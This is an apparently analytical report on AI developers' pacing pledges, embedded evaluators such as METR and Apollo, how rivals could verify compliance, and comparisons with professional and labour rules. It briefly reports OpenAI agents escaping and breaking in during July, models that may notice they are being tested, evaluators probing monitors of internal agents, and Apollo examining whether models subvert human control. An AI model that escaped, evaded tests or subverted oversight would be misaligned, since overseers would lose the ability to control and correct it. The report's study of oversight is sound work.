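OpenAI paused model training after its agents' escape in July, and Anthropic announced its own temporary changes of pace later in the summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Rivals have little to respond to when a company pauses after an accident, because they don't know how long the pause will last or what would trigger another.

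Companies kept releasing new models after the September endorsements. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. The previous record was 169, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2's score later that month.

The companies had not promised to move at a particular speed, so they did not break a promise with their November models. The pacing Amodei proposed also allows for new models, and some of the work on the November ones probably began before his September essay.

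Compliance would be easier to judge if the agreement set a numerical limit. The best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the companies had agreed to keep to that rate, a five-point gain should have taken just over four months, and anyone could have checked whether that much time had passed since the last record. Without a number, Anthropic can describe almost any speed as slower than it would otherwise have gone. Its rivals can't prove otherwise, and they can't use its restraint as a reason for their own.

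There is better evidence about speed inside Anthropic. METR, the non-profit evaluator, reported on 5 November that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration. Only the last weeks of the period since October 2025 came after Amodei's first essay, so the finding shows how fast Anthropic was going when it offered to slow down but is little evidence of whether it then did.

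METR's report also raised the question of who decides that a limit has been reached. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. These assessments differed only by days and in wording, but Anthropic was applying its own definition to its own data. Rivals would have much more to argue about when deciding whether another company had reached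 its threshold.

### What a 14-day wait achieves

Amodei gave the first figures for pacing in his second essay, on 30 November. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it had let staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

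Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times interprets the gap between his recommendation and Anthropic's wait as a sign of pressure from investors, because Anthropic had gone public earlier that month and its shares had since dipped below their issue price. Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait over time. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected the wait to hurt the company much.

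A 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make them twice as fast, 14 days of work with the old one would take only seven with the new one, so they lose a week. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude once runaway self-improvement begins. Across those generations, 14-day waits would add about six weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add six to nine months.

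Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving in fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the car to stop, but after the second essay he thought the proposed speed was more like 85.

The comparison is fair at today's speed, but the wait would matter more if models started to build their successors in days. However fast research became, if each model helped to build the next, a 14-day wait would allow no more than 26 new models a year, and the longer wait no more than four to six. Amodei defends the wait as a way to keep a new model from starting on its successor immediately. Models do not yet work that fast, and Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts. Even so, the promise is specific enough for a rival to adopt word for word, unlike "we need to pace the frontier".

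### Can firms compete on safety?

Amodei has long argued for what he calls a "race to the top", a way to spread restraint that needs no promise from rivals. One company adopts a safer practice and gains from it, and others copy it so as not to lose out.

In the second essay, Amodei describes how this works in hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports similar effects among customers and the media, and accepts that competition also discourages responsible practices.

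In the two-firm example, this reward would have to exceed $400 million a quarter for both firms to hold back without a pact. When both firms raced, each earned $300 million a quarter, and a firm that held back alone earned $100 million. Suppose that a firm that is visibly safer than its rival takes recruits and customers worth x a quarter from it. If x is below $200 million, both firms still race. If x is between $200 million and $400 million, each firm does better by doing the opposite of its rival, so one holds back and the other races. Above $400 million, each firm does better by holding back whatever its rival does.

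Embedded evaluators are the best recent example in Amodei's favour. Anthropic committed to them in September without waiting for anyone else, Altman called them a great idea, and by mid-November OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors. But evaluators slow a developer down only slightly. If a rival copied the 14-day wait or, better still, lengthened it, that would be stronger evidence that competition can lead companies to slow down.

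Mowshowitz accepts that the hiring effect is real but doubts that it is enough. He argues that Anthropic's idea of "the top" is still woefully inadequate, so other companies could match it and remain dangerous. He also worries that applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead rivals about its importance.

His main objection is that Anthropic tries to lead in capability so that others will copy its safety practices, but its lead also makes them build faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company behind the leader can still influence the others, though less. The case for staying in the lead therefore depends on how much influence a company would lose by dropping to second place, and he gives no estimate of that.

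### Who sets the pace, and the lead over China

Critics who would welcome a slower race may still not want its leader to design the slowdown. Karpf objects that an industry should not police itself and that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. That objection applies to any pace the companies agree on among themselves, since a uniform slowdown would tend to preserve their current ranking. David Sacks, a former Trump official, has accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the company and burden its competitors.

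Amodei's proposals for legislation partly answer this suspicion. He wants a law to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators as well as limits on speed, and to let states impose stricter rules in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law. A company that wanted rules to suit itself would be unlikely to ask for stricter state rules or continued liability. But large firms can afford audits more easily than small ones, so some suspicion remains.

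On the night of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The challenge was clever because he and others had spent the day arguing that a slowdown would let China catch up. The companies could either hold back alone and take that risk, or refuse and let him call them insincere. Anthropic's steps in November only partly meet the challenge, but they do show that a leading company can give up a few weeks without losing its place.

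Amodei agrees with Sacks that competition with China limits how much American companies can slow down. He wrote that if they slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead and endanger national security. But he thinks they can show restraint within that limit, because going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. He also wants to keep export controls on chips, which could lengthen the lead.

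The two men therefore disagree mostly about how long the lead is and how much of it is worth giving up. A slowdown that China doesn't join can't gain more time than the lead itself, so a six-month lead would allow a delay of at most six months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which would require a longer lead or a Chinese government that also wanted to slow down.

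## Can the parties tell whether a rival is cheating?

Rivals can fairly easily check promises about products on sale, but they have almost no way to check the promises that matter most for pacing, which concern what a developer does with models it hasn't released. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit learn far more than a rival could. However, the companies limit what the evaluators may publish, and a company that set out to deceive them would still have many ways to do so.

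### What an observer would have to see

Promises about what a product may do without asking are the easiest to check. A rival can buy an AI agent, give it a bill to pay and see whether it stops for approval. But this test shows only the developer's own settings. If a bank changes them, the evidence is in the bank's records, and other banks can't tell whether a clerk or a script approved a transfer.

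The table runs from the breach that is easiest for an outsider to see to the hardest.

| What the promise limits | What someone has to observe | Who can observe it | How a firm could hide a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A released product's permissions | Whether it acts without asking | Any customer | Looser settings for selected customers |
| The size of a training run | How many chips ran, and for how long | Data-centre operators and, roughly, power suppliers | Spreading the run out or mixing it with customers' work |
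| Internal use of a new model | Who used it, when and for what | Staff and embedded evaluators | Giving it to a small team and calling it a test |
| AI's share of research | What AI contributed to each advance | Nobody directly, though insiders can estimate it | Choosing a flattering measure |

Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research limits internal use. Anyone checking it needs to know when training ended, when researchers got access and what they did with the model, none of which they can learn from launch dates. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) counts the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees among the most useful dates METR obtained from the company.

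Even insiders can only estimate AI's share of research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Staff surveys don't settle the matter either. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

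These measurements are too imprecise to show whether a company is obeying a limit on the pace of improvement. If rivals had agreed to improve their models no more than 1.5 times as fast as before, METR's plausible range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times, would be consistent with both compliance and a breach at twice the limit.

### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two researchers in AI governance, proposed a scheme that doesn't require anyone to measure speed. Developers would pause when a model fails a test. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes how it would work:

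1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.
2. A model fails by showing such a capability.
3. Its developer pauses further work on it.
4. Other developers receive notice of the failure.
5. They pause development of similar models.
6. Researchers investigate the capability and look for ways to contain it.
7. Work resumes once the developers have met defined safety thresholds.

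The scheme's main attraction is that when a developer finds a danger, its rivals have to stop too. This makes the developer more likely to report a failed test.

Still, a developer that tests less rigorously will find fewer reasons to stop. The notice could also help a rival by revealing that a capability is achievable. A rival that doesn't want to pause can argue that its own model isn't similar, and everyone has a reason to declare the problem solved early.

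In the loosest version, each developer decides under public pressure whether to pause, independently of the others. This raises little antitrust concern, but it fails if the public never hears about the test result or loses interest before the danger has passed.

In another version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. A shared auditor can apply the same tests to everyone, which removes much of the advantage of lenient testing. But a developer could submit a weakened copy of its model, hide a stronger one from the auditor, or let the contract lapse after an unwelcome result.

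Under a formal agreement, a developer that keeps working during a pause breaches a contract with its rivals. This makes cheating more serious once proven but no easier to prove, and the parties would probably argue about whether two models were similar. A formal agreement also carries the greatest antitrust risk of these versions. By early December 2026, no group of frontier developers had publicly adopted any of them.

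### METR inside Anthropic

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pacing. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and it can't veto publication of their risk analyses.

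Earlier reviewers had weaker rights. The terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) let Anthropic block publication or redact anything, although it did neither.

METR's most detailed look inside Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny, METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that it gave METR more than expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

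METR published its conclusions a week after the work ended. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

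Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This is plausible and would be a problem for any pacing agreement, because the details a rival needs to check a company's speed may also help that rival go faster. An evaluator can see the details and share only a verdict, but the rival then has to trust the evaluator's judgement.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish enough evidence for outsiders to reach their own view. Cotra, who works at METR, also thinks companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify cleanly. Competitors find it hard to share details privately, so they mostly learn about each other's work from public documents. The November assessment included a conclusion about Anthropic's pace but left out much of what competitors would need to judge that conclusion.

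Yet METR found something that rivals could not have learned from published documents. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

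Other details are less reassuring. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, a figure a pacing agreement might well depend on. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. One METR team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

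### OpenAI's four agreements

In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI too. The agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, are narrower.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing or internal use | Six people for four months; two public reports |
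| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, unpaid; one public report |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

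OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the deal.

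Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Unreleased models are where a developer would most likely hide a breach of a pacing agreement. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, an unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company might learn of a problem, but its rivals would not. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends and any request for further access.

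Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

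### What a bank examiner can do

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In the United States, resident bank examiners have legal powers, while METR has only its contract and the threat of bad publicity. The examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank can't make them leave. Their agency can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its managers.

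Bank examiners' findings are normally confidential. Confidentiality works when the examiner's own agency can punish the bank. In an agreement among AI developers, the other parties would have to respond to a breach, so they would need to know about it.

Legal powers don't guarantee that regulators will stop misconduct either. By early 2010, the resident examiners at Wells Fargo knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints about its sales practices. Employees kept opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for, and regulators didn't fine the bank for this until 2016.

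### Checks that need less trust

A large training run is hard to hide completely because it uses so much electricity. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.2 kilowatts, a run on 100,000 chips needs 120 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. But a company with a million chips could do the same work on 30,000 of them in 300 days instead of 90, and the run might look like ordinary customer traffic. Even then, monitoring would remove much of the benefit of cheating by forcing the company to train so slowly.

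Stronger monitoring would also check what the chips compute. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later compare it with the developer's account. That would require chip makers' cooperation and a reliable record of who owns the chips. Existing rules require much less. The European Union requires developers to notify it when training passes a set amount of computing, but developers measure that amount themselves. The Chip Security bill, which Mowshowitz lists among Amodei's requests to Congress, deals with where exported chips are, which doesn't show what they are computing.

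Counting chips would also not have revealed the acceleration at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. A company can therefore keep to a limit on computing power while its progress doubles in speed.

Outsiders can test released models without the developer's permission, but these tests come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the behaviour behind the July break-ins by OpenAI's agents, because it arose much earlier in development. Models may also notice that they are being tested. The pace of progress is also harder to see from outside. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once without lasting acceleration, but data on the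 internal models rule this out. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which makes public tests less informative.

Employees can reveal what a company hides from outsiders. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects staff who work on safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and follow their own published safety frameworks. The law should therefore protect these staff if they report a broken pacing pledge that was part of the company's framework. It probably wouldn't protect them if they reported a broken promise made only to rivals.

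A breach is harder to hide when more people know about it. If each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a breach known to 200 people has an 87% chance of being reported that year, and one known to 20 people has an 18% chance. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer employees may know enough to notice a breach, so whistleblowing could become less effective just as pacing becomes more important.

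### Would an invited evaluator catch a cheat?

Evaluators have been good at finding flaws that companies didn't know they had. METR's *Updates* describes three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI in which testers found several new vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor the companies' internal AI agents. But both companies wanted to know about those weaknesses, whereas a company evading an agreement would try to steer evaluators away from the evidence.

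An evaluator's chance of finding a violation depends heavily on who chooses which training runs it inspects. If a developer carries out five forbidden runs among hundreds of permitted ones, and the evaluator inspects a random tenth of the total, it has about a 41% chance of selecting at least one forbidden run. With 20 forbidden runs, the chance is about 88%. If the developer chooses the tenth, or leaves some runs off the list, the chance could be zero. Under the OpenAI agreements, METR can direct its own searches, but only within one selected run.

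Evaluators also need to be able to keep working if a company withdraws their access. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it doesn't depend on fees from the companies it assesses. But it does use access and free tokens from several of them for its research, and a company could withdraw those after a critical report.

An evaluator who caught a cheat could report it to the company's board and, within the limits on redaction, to the public. If the evaluator worked as quickly as METR did in the autumn, regular reports would let rivals speed up in response within roughly a quarter, the delay assumed in the two-firm example. But no evaluator can fine a developer or stop a training run.

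A law requiring embedded evaluators, as Amodei proposes, could at least stop a company from expelling one after a bad report. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. Lawmakers could then see the redacted evidence without Anthropic having to give it to competitors.

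## Do professional rules and technical standards hold up better than company pledges?

Professional rules have mostly held up better than company pledges, because a public authority decides who may do the work and can withdraw that permission. Airliners still carry two pilots, although aircraft makers have pressed for years to let one sleep while the other flies alone. But such an authority can also allow machines to do the work, as Utah has begun to do with prescription renewals.

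Technical standards are weaker. Most are voluntary until a law, a customer or an insurer requires them. Those that cover human oversight mainly require that a person be able to step in, and a firm can meet that requirement without giving anyone the time to step in.

### Why a profession can punish its members

A company that breaks a joint pledge faces criticism, but a lawyer who breaks the profession's rules can lose the right to practise. Changing employers doesn't help, because the licence is personal. Clients can also sue for carelessness. In the two-firm example, both threats work like a fine on the firm that races, except that they fall on the individual who skipped the check.

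A legal monopoly can stop outsiders from undercutting professionals who follow the rules. In January 2023 the start-up DoNotPay planned to have an AI system feed arguments through an earpiece to a defendant in traffic court. Its chief executive, Joshua Browder, dropped the plan after state bar officials warned that he could be prosecuted for practising law without a licence.

Each of these supports can fail. Disciplinary bodies rely heavily on complaints, so they seldom hear about a skipped check that did no visible harm. An employer or insurer often pays the damages. The monopoly covers work done for other people, so it doesn't stop someone from asking a chatbot instead of hiring a lawyer. Professions also want to protect their incomes, which makes their rules look self-serving and sometimes brings them into conflict with antitrust law.

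### Lawyers must check the machine's work

The American Bar Association (ABA) applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Lawyers must understand the limits of the tools they use, protect clients' secrets and verify what they submit to a court. Managers must set policies on AI and make reasonable efforts to ensure staff follow them. The ABA can't discipline anyone, but most states base their binding rules on its model rules.

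The opinion lets lawyers decide how much to check. It allows less checking for tools designed specifically for legal work, particularly when the lawyer's past experience gives good reason to rely on them. A commentary in the National Law Review calls this guidance wrong and notes that Mississippi's bar adopted the passage verbatim. In 2024 Stanford researchers found that leading legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Current tools are probably better, but the passage still lets lawyers check a tool less as they come to trust it. Claude Code's testers came to approve dangerous commands in the same way.

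Courts have punished lawyers who didn't check AI output. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. By the end of 2025, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database had recorded more than 500 decisions worldwide involving invented material, many of them in cases where people represented themselves.

Fines of that size are probably too small to change behaviour. Suppose checking a brief's citations takes an hour that the lawyer could bill at $400. If the AI invents a case in one in 50 briefs, and half of those are caught, a $5,000 fine has an expected cost of only $50 per unchecked brief. A suspension that cost the lawyer $100,000 in income would have an expected cost of $1,000, enough to make checking worthwhile.

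In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, concluded that fines weren't deterring lawyers from filing fake citations generated by AI. She removed three lawyers from a case, referred them to the state bar and ordered them to show her decision to their other clients. Only one of them had used ChatGPT. She punished the other two for nominal oversight, because they had put their names to the filings without checking the citations.

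An invented case is unusually easy to catch because the opposing side can look it up. If a lawyer lets AI choose a weak strategy or accept a poor settlement, the client may never find out. The sanctions therefore show that courts can enforce a duty to check facts, but they are much weaker evidence of whether lawyers still exercise judgement.

Regulators have also begun to license firms built around AI. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees solicitors in England and Wales, authorized Garfield AI, a firm that helps small businesses recover unpaid debts. The client must approve each step, the system may not propose case law, and named solicitors are accountable for its work. Philip Young, a co-founder, said he would check every output at first and later check only a sample. Arizona, which lets people who aren't lawyers own law firms, approved the AI-based firm Eudia Counsel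 the same year.

Such firms keep a licensed person accountable but have that person read less. If sampling is cheap and clients are satisfied, traditional firms will have a reason to ask for the same terms. Lawyers who check everything will then lose the monopoly's protection from competitors who don't.

### Who has the final say over a prescription?

American doctors have similar duties. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license them, advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for decisions they make with AI and should be able to explain why they followed or rejected its advice.

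Requiring a doctor to make a decision doesn't guarantee that the doctor thinks about it. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, nobody could have opened the patients' files. A fairly simple computer program had selected the claims. Cigna disputed the account.

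Utah is testing whether AI can handle routine prescription renewals without a doctor's signature. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state relaxes its rules for an AI system made by the company Doctronic. The system covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Physicians review its output for the first 250 patients, and some cases go to a person automatically.

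The trial was still in its physician-reviewed phase when the company described its early results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, physicians would disagree with about 65 of the 720 renewals the AI recommended per 1,000 requests.

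A disagreement isn't always an error by the AI, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has started an independent review. The sample is also too small to rule out rare harm. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 500, there would be a 61% chance of no such mistake among the first 250 patients.

The information available to the system also matters. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the trial should require access to a patient's existing health records, and compares this with the information used for ordinary renewals elsewhere in American healthcare. The comparison is fair because a busy doctor may also renew a prescription after a quick look. Requiring a doctor also carries risks, since patients who can't get an appointment may go without their medicine.

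The trial shows how a profession can lose its monopoly without consenting. A state office can suspend the relevant rules for one company, and doctors elsewhere may then have to compete with a cheaper service. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a law firm's analysis, raises the questions of whether existing definitions of "prescriber" already exclude AI and whether other states will respond by requiring a live, licensed human. Until states settle these questions, whether a doctor has the final say over renewals depends partly on where the patient lives.

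### Why airliners still have two pilots

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft makers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. Some long flights that now need three or four pilots could operate with two. In 2023 AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reported that Airbus and Dassault were advocating this, and that European regulators were considering limited use as early as 2027.

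The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The study, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), drew on a large survey, industry interviews, and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. The procedure tested let one pilot leave for 150 minutes, including the time to wake up and be briefed.

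They concluded that equal safety could not currently be demonstrated, for several reasons:

- **Cross-checking.** A lone pilot has nobody to catch a mistake. In one simulated emergency, the pilot made an error in choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only after the colleague came back.
- **Incapacity.** An earlier simulation suggested that a pilot notices a colleague's incapacity in about 90 seconds on average. Sensors were slower and less accurate, especially when the impairment was subtle.
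- **Sleep.** A woken pilot's thinking can remain impaired for up to 35 minutes. The test procedure barred that pilot from decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants found this hard to obey in an emergency, particularly when the sleeper was the captain.
- **Bodily needs.** A pilot who can't leave the seat may urgently need a toilet before the other is fit to take over.

Rutten and colleagues did not prove that the idea is unsafe. They couldn't judge how well some of the systems meant to support a lone pilot would work, because manufacturers had not shared the details. They also expected little economic benefit unless regulators changed the limits on pilots' working hours, which may help explain why airlines haven't pushed harder for it.

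EASA accepted the conclusion for current cockpits and said that new cockpit technology must first prove its benefit in ordinary two-pilot flights. FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reported that the agency had already moved its expected decision to the end of the decade. The rulemaking task originally concerned EASA's plan to introduce extended minimum-crew operations, but EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) now describes it as a task on "smart cockpits" and lists it as on hold.

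The burden of proof probably did more to keep a second pilot in the cockpit than pilots' professional ethics did. A manufacturer has to show that a smaller crew is as safe before an airline may use one, and an airline can't gain by moving first because it needs the regulator's permission to fly. AI developers' pledges usually let the company remove a check unless somebody can show that doing so is dangerous.

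Pilots' unions help keep regulators cautious. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation announced in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* that it had joined a campaign led by pilots' associations. The unions have jobs to protect, but their argument about cross-checking matches the study's findings.

Union opposition hasn't always prevented cuts to cockpit crews. American pilots fought to keep a third crew member until a presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two people could fly new airliners safely. Automation had taken over much of the flight engineer's work, and the job gradually disappeared. Crews can therefore shrink when regulators find the evidence convincing, and a safety rule presumably should allow that.

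A US aviation case shows what can happen once a regulator grants exceptions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had allowed specially trained pilots to fly certain two-pilot Cessna business jets alone. In September 2026 it withdrew the exemptions because of "widespread noncompliance" with their training conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A month later, the agency's head supported exploring other ways to let pilots fly the jets alone (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). The FAA's review uncovered the violations, and the agency could then end the permission, which no one can do under the voluntary AI pledges.

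### A ban on automation that protects jobs

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts have a limit on automation even though they lack a profession's monopoly. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), bargains with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations. USMX's *Master Contract* runs from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2030.

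The ban on full automation dates from the previous contract. According to FreightWaves, the union's president, Harold Daggett, told members in 2018 that the contract would rule out fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery "devoid of" human interaction. The contract allowed semi-automated equipment only after both sides agreed on staffing and worker protections, according to wording quoted in Fortune (2024). USMX's *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025) keeps the 2018 terms in force until 2030 except where the parties changed them.

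This agreement is stronger than an AI pledge for several reasons. It covers competing employers, so a terminal that keeps its workers doesn't lose business to a fully automated one on the same coast. Workers can see a new crane arrive, so a breach is difficult to hide. The contract also provides for audits and arbitration. The union can strike when a contract expires, which gives employers a reason to take its demands seriously. In October 2024, it closed the ports for three days.

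The ban still gives people little say over what the machines do. The union had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, but it settled for a deal that allows new technology and includes job guarantees, as The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6 Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* reports. Employers agreed to add one job for each semi-automated crane. In New Jersey, those workers will maintain the equipment rather than operate it, according to ZNetwork's *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 such cranes to its existing 116.

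A mechanic employed to service a crane may have no power to refuse a particular lift. A contract could protect human authority by specifying who can stop the crane and when a lift needs approval. Such terms might require fewer workers than the job guarantee, so the union would have less reason to bargain for them.

Unions can also trade away their veto. West Coast dockworkers let employers automate terminals from 2008 in return for better benefits. The Pacific Maritime Association (2025), which represents those employers, cites a study of the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. The study found that automated terminals had 44% higher container throughput than the others, and that their paid union hours grew more than twice as much. The association has an interest in that result, and busier terminals may have been the ones that automated. But if the finding is right, workers could gain from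 giving up control, and the public would have no part in the negotiation.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A technical standard is a published specification, usually written by a committee of engineers and other specialists. A company gives up no freedom by adopting a standard if it can drop it later. Certification adds an outside auditor, who can withdraw a certificate that customers may have come to expect.

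ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by two international standards organizations, is the main standard for how firms manage AI. A certified firm must assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep improving its procedures. But it can largely decide for itself which AI actions need human approval, so certification shows that a firm has a system for managing oversight, but not that its reviewers catch mistakes.

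Large buyers can make a standard compulsory for their suppliers. If every major bank required AI agents that make payments to wait for a named person's approval, a developer would have to support that approval step to sell to any of them.

Insurers could apply similar pressure. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links certification to insurance and includes controls for flagging risky outputs to people. A firm that ignored those controls might lose its insurance as well as its certificate. But insurers care mainly about losses they would have to pay, so they have less reason to protect a person's authority over decisions that seldom lead to claims.

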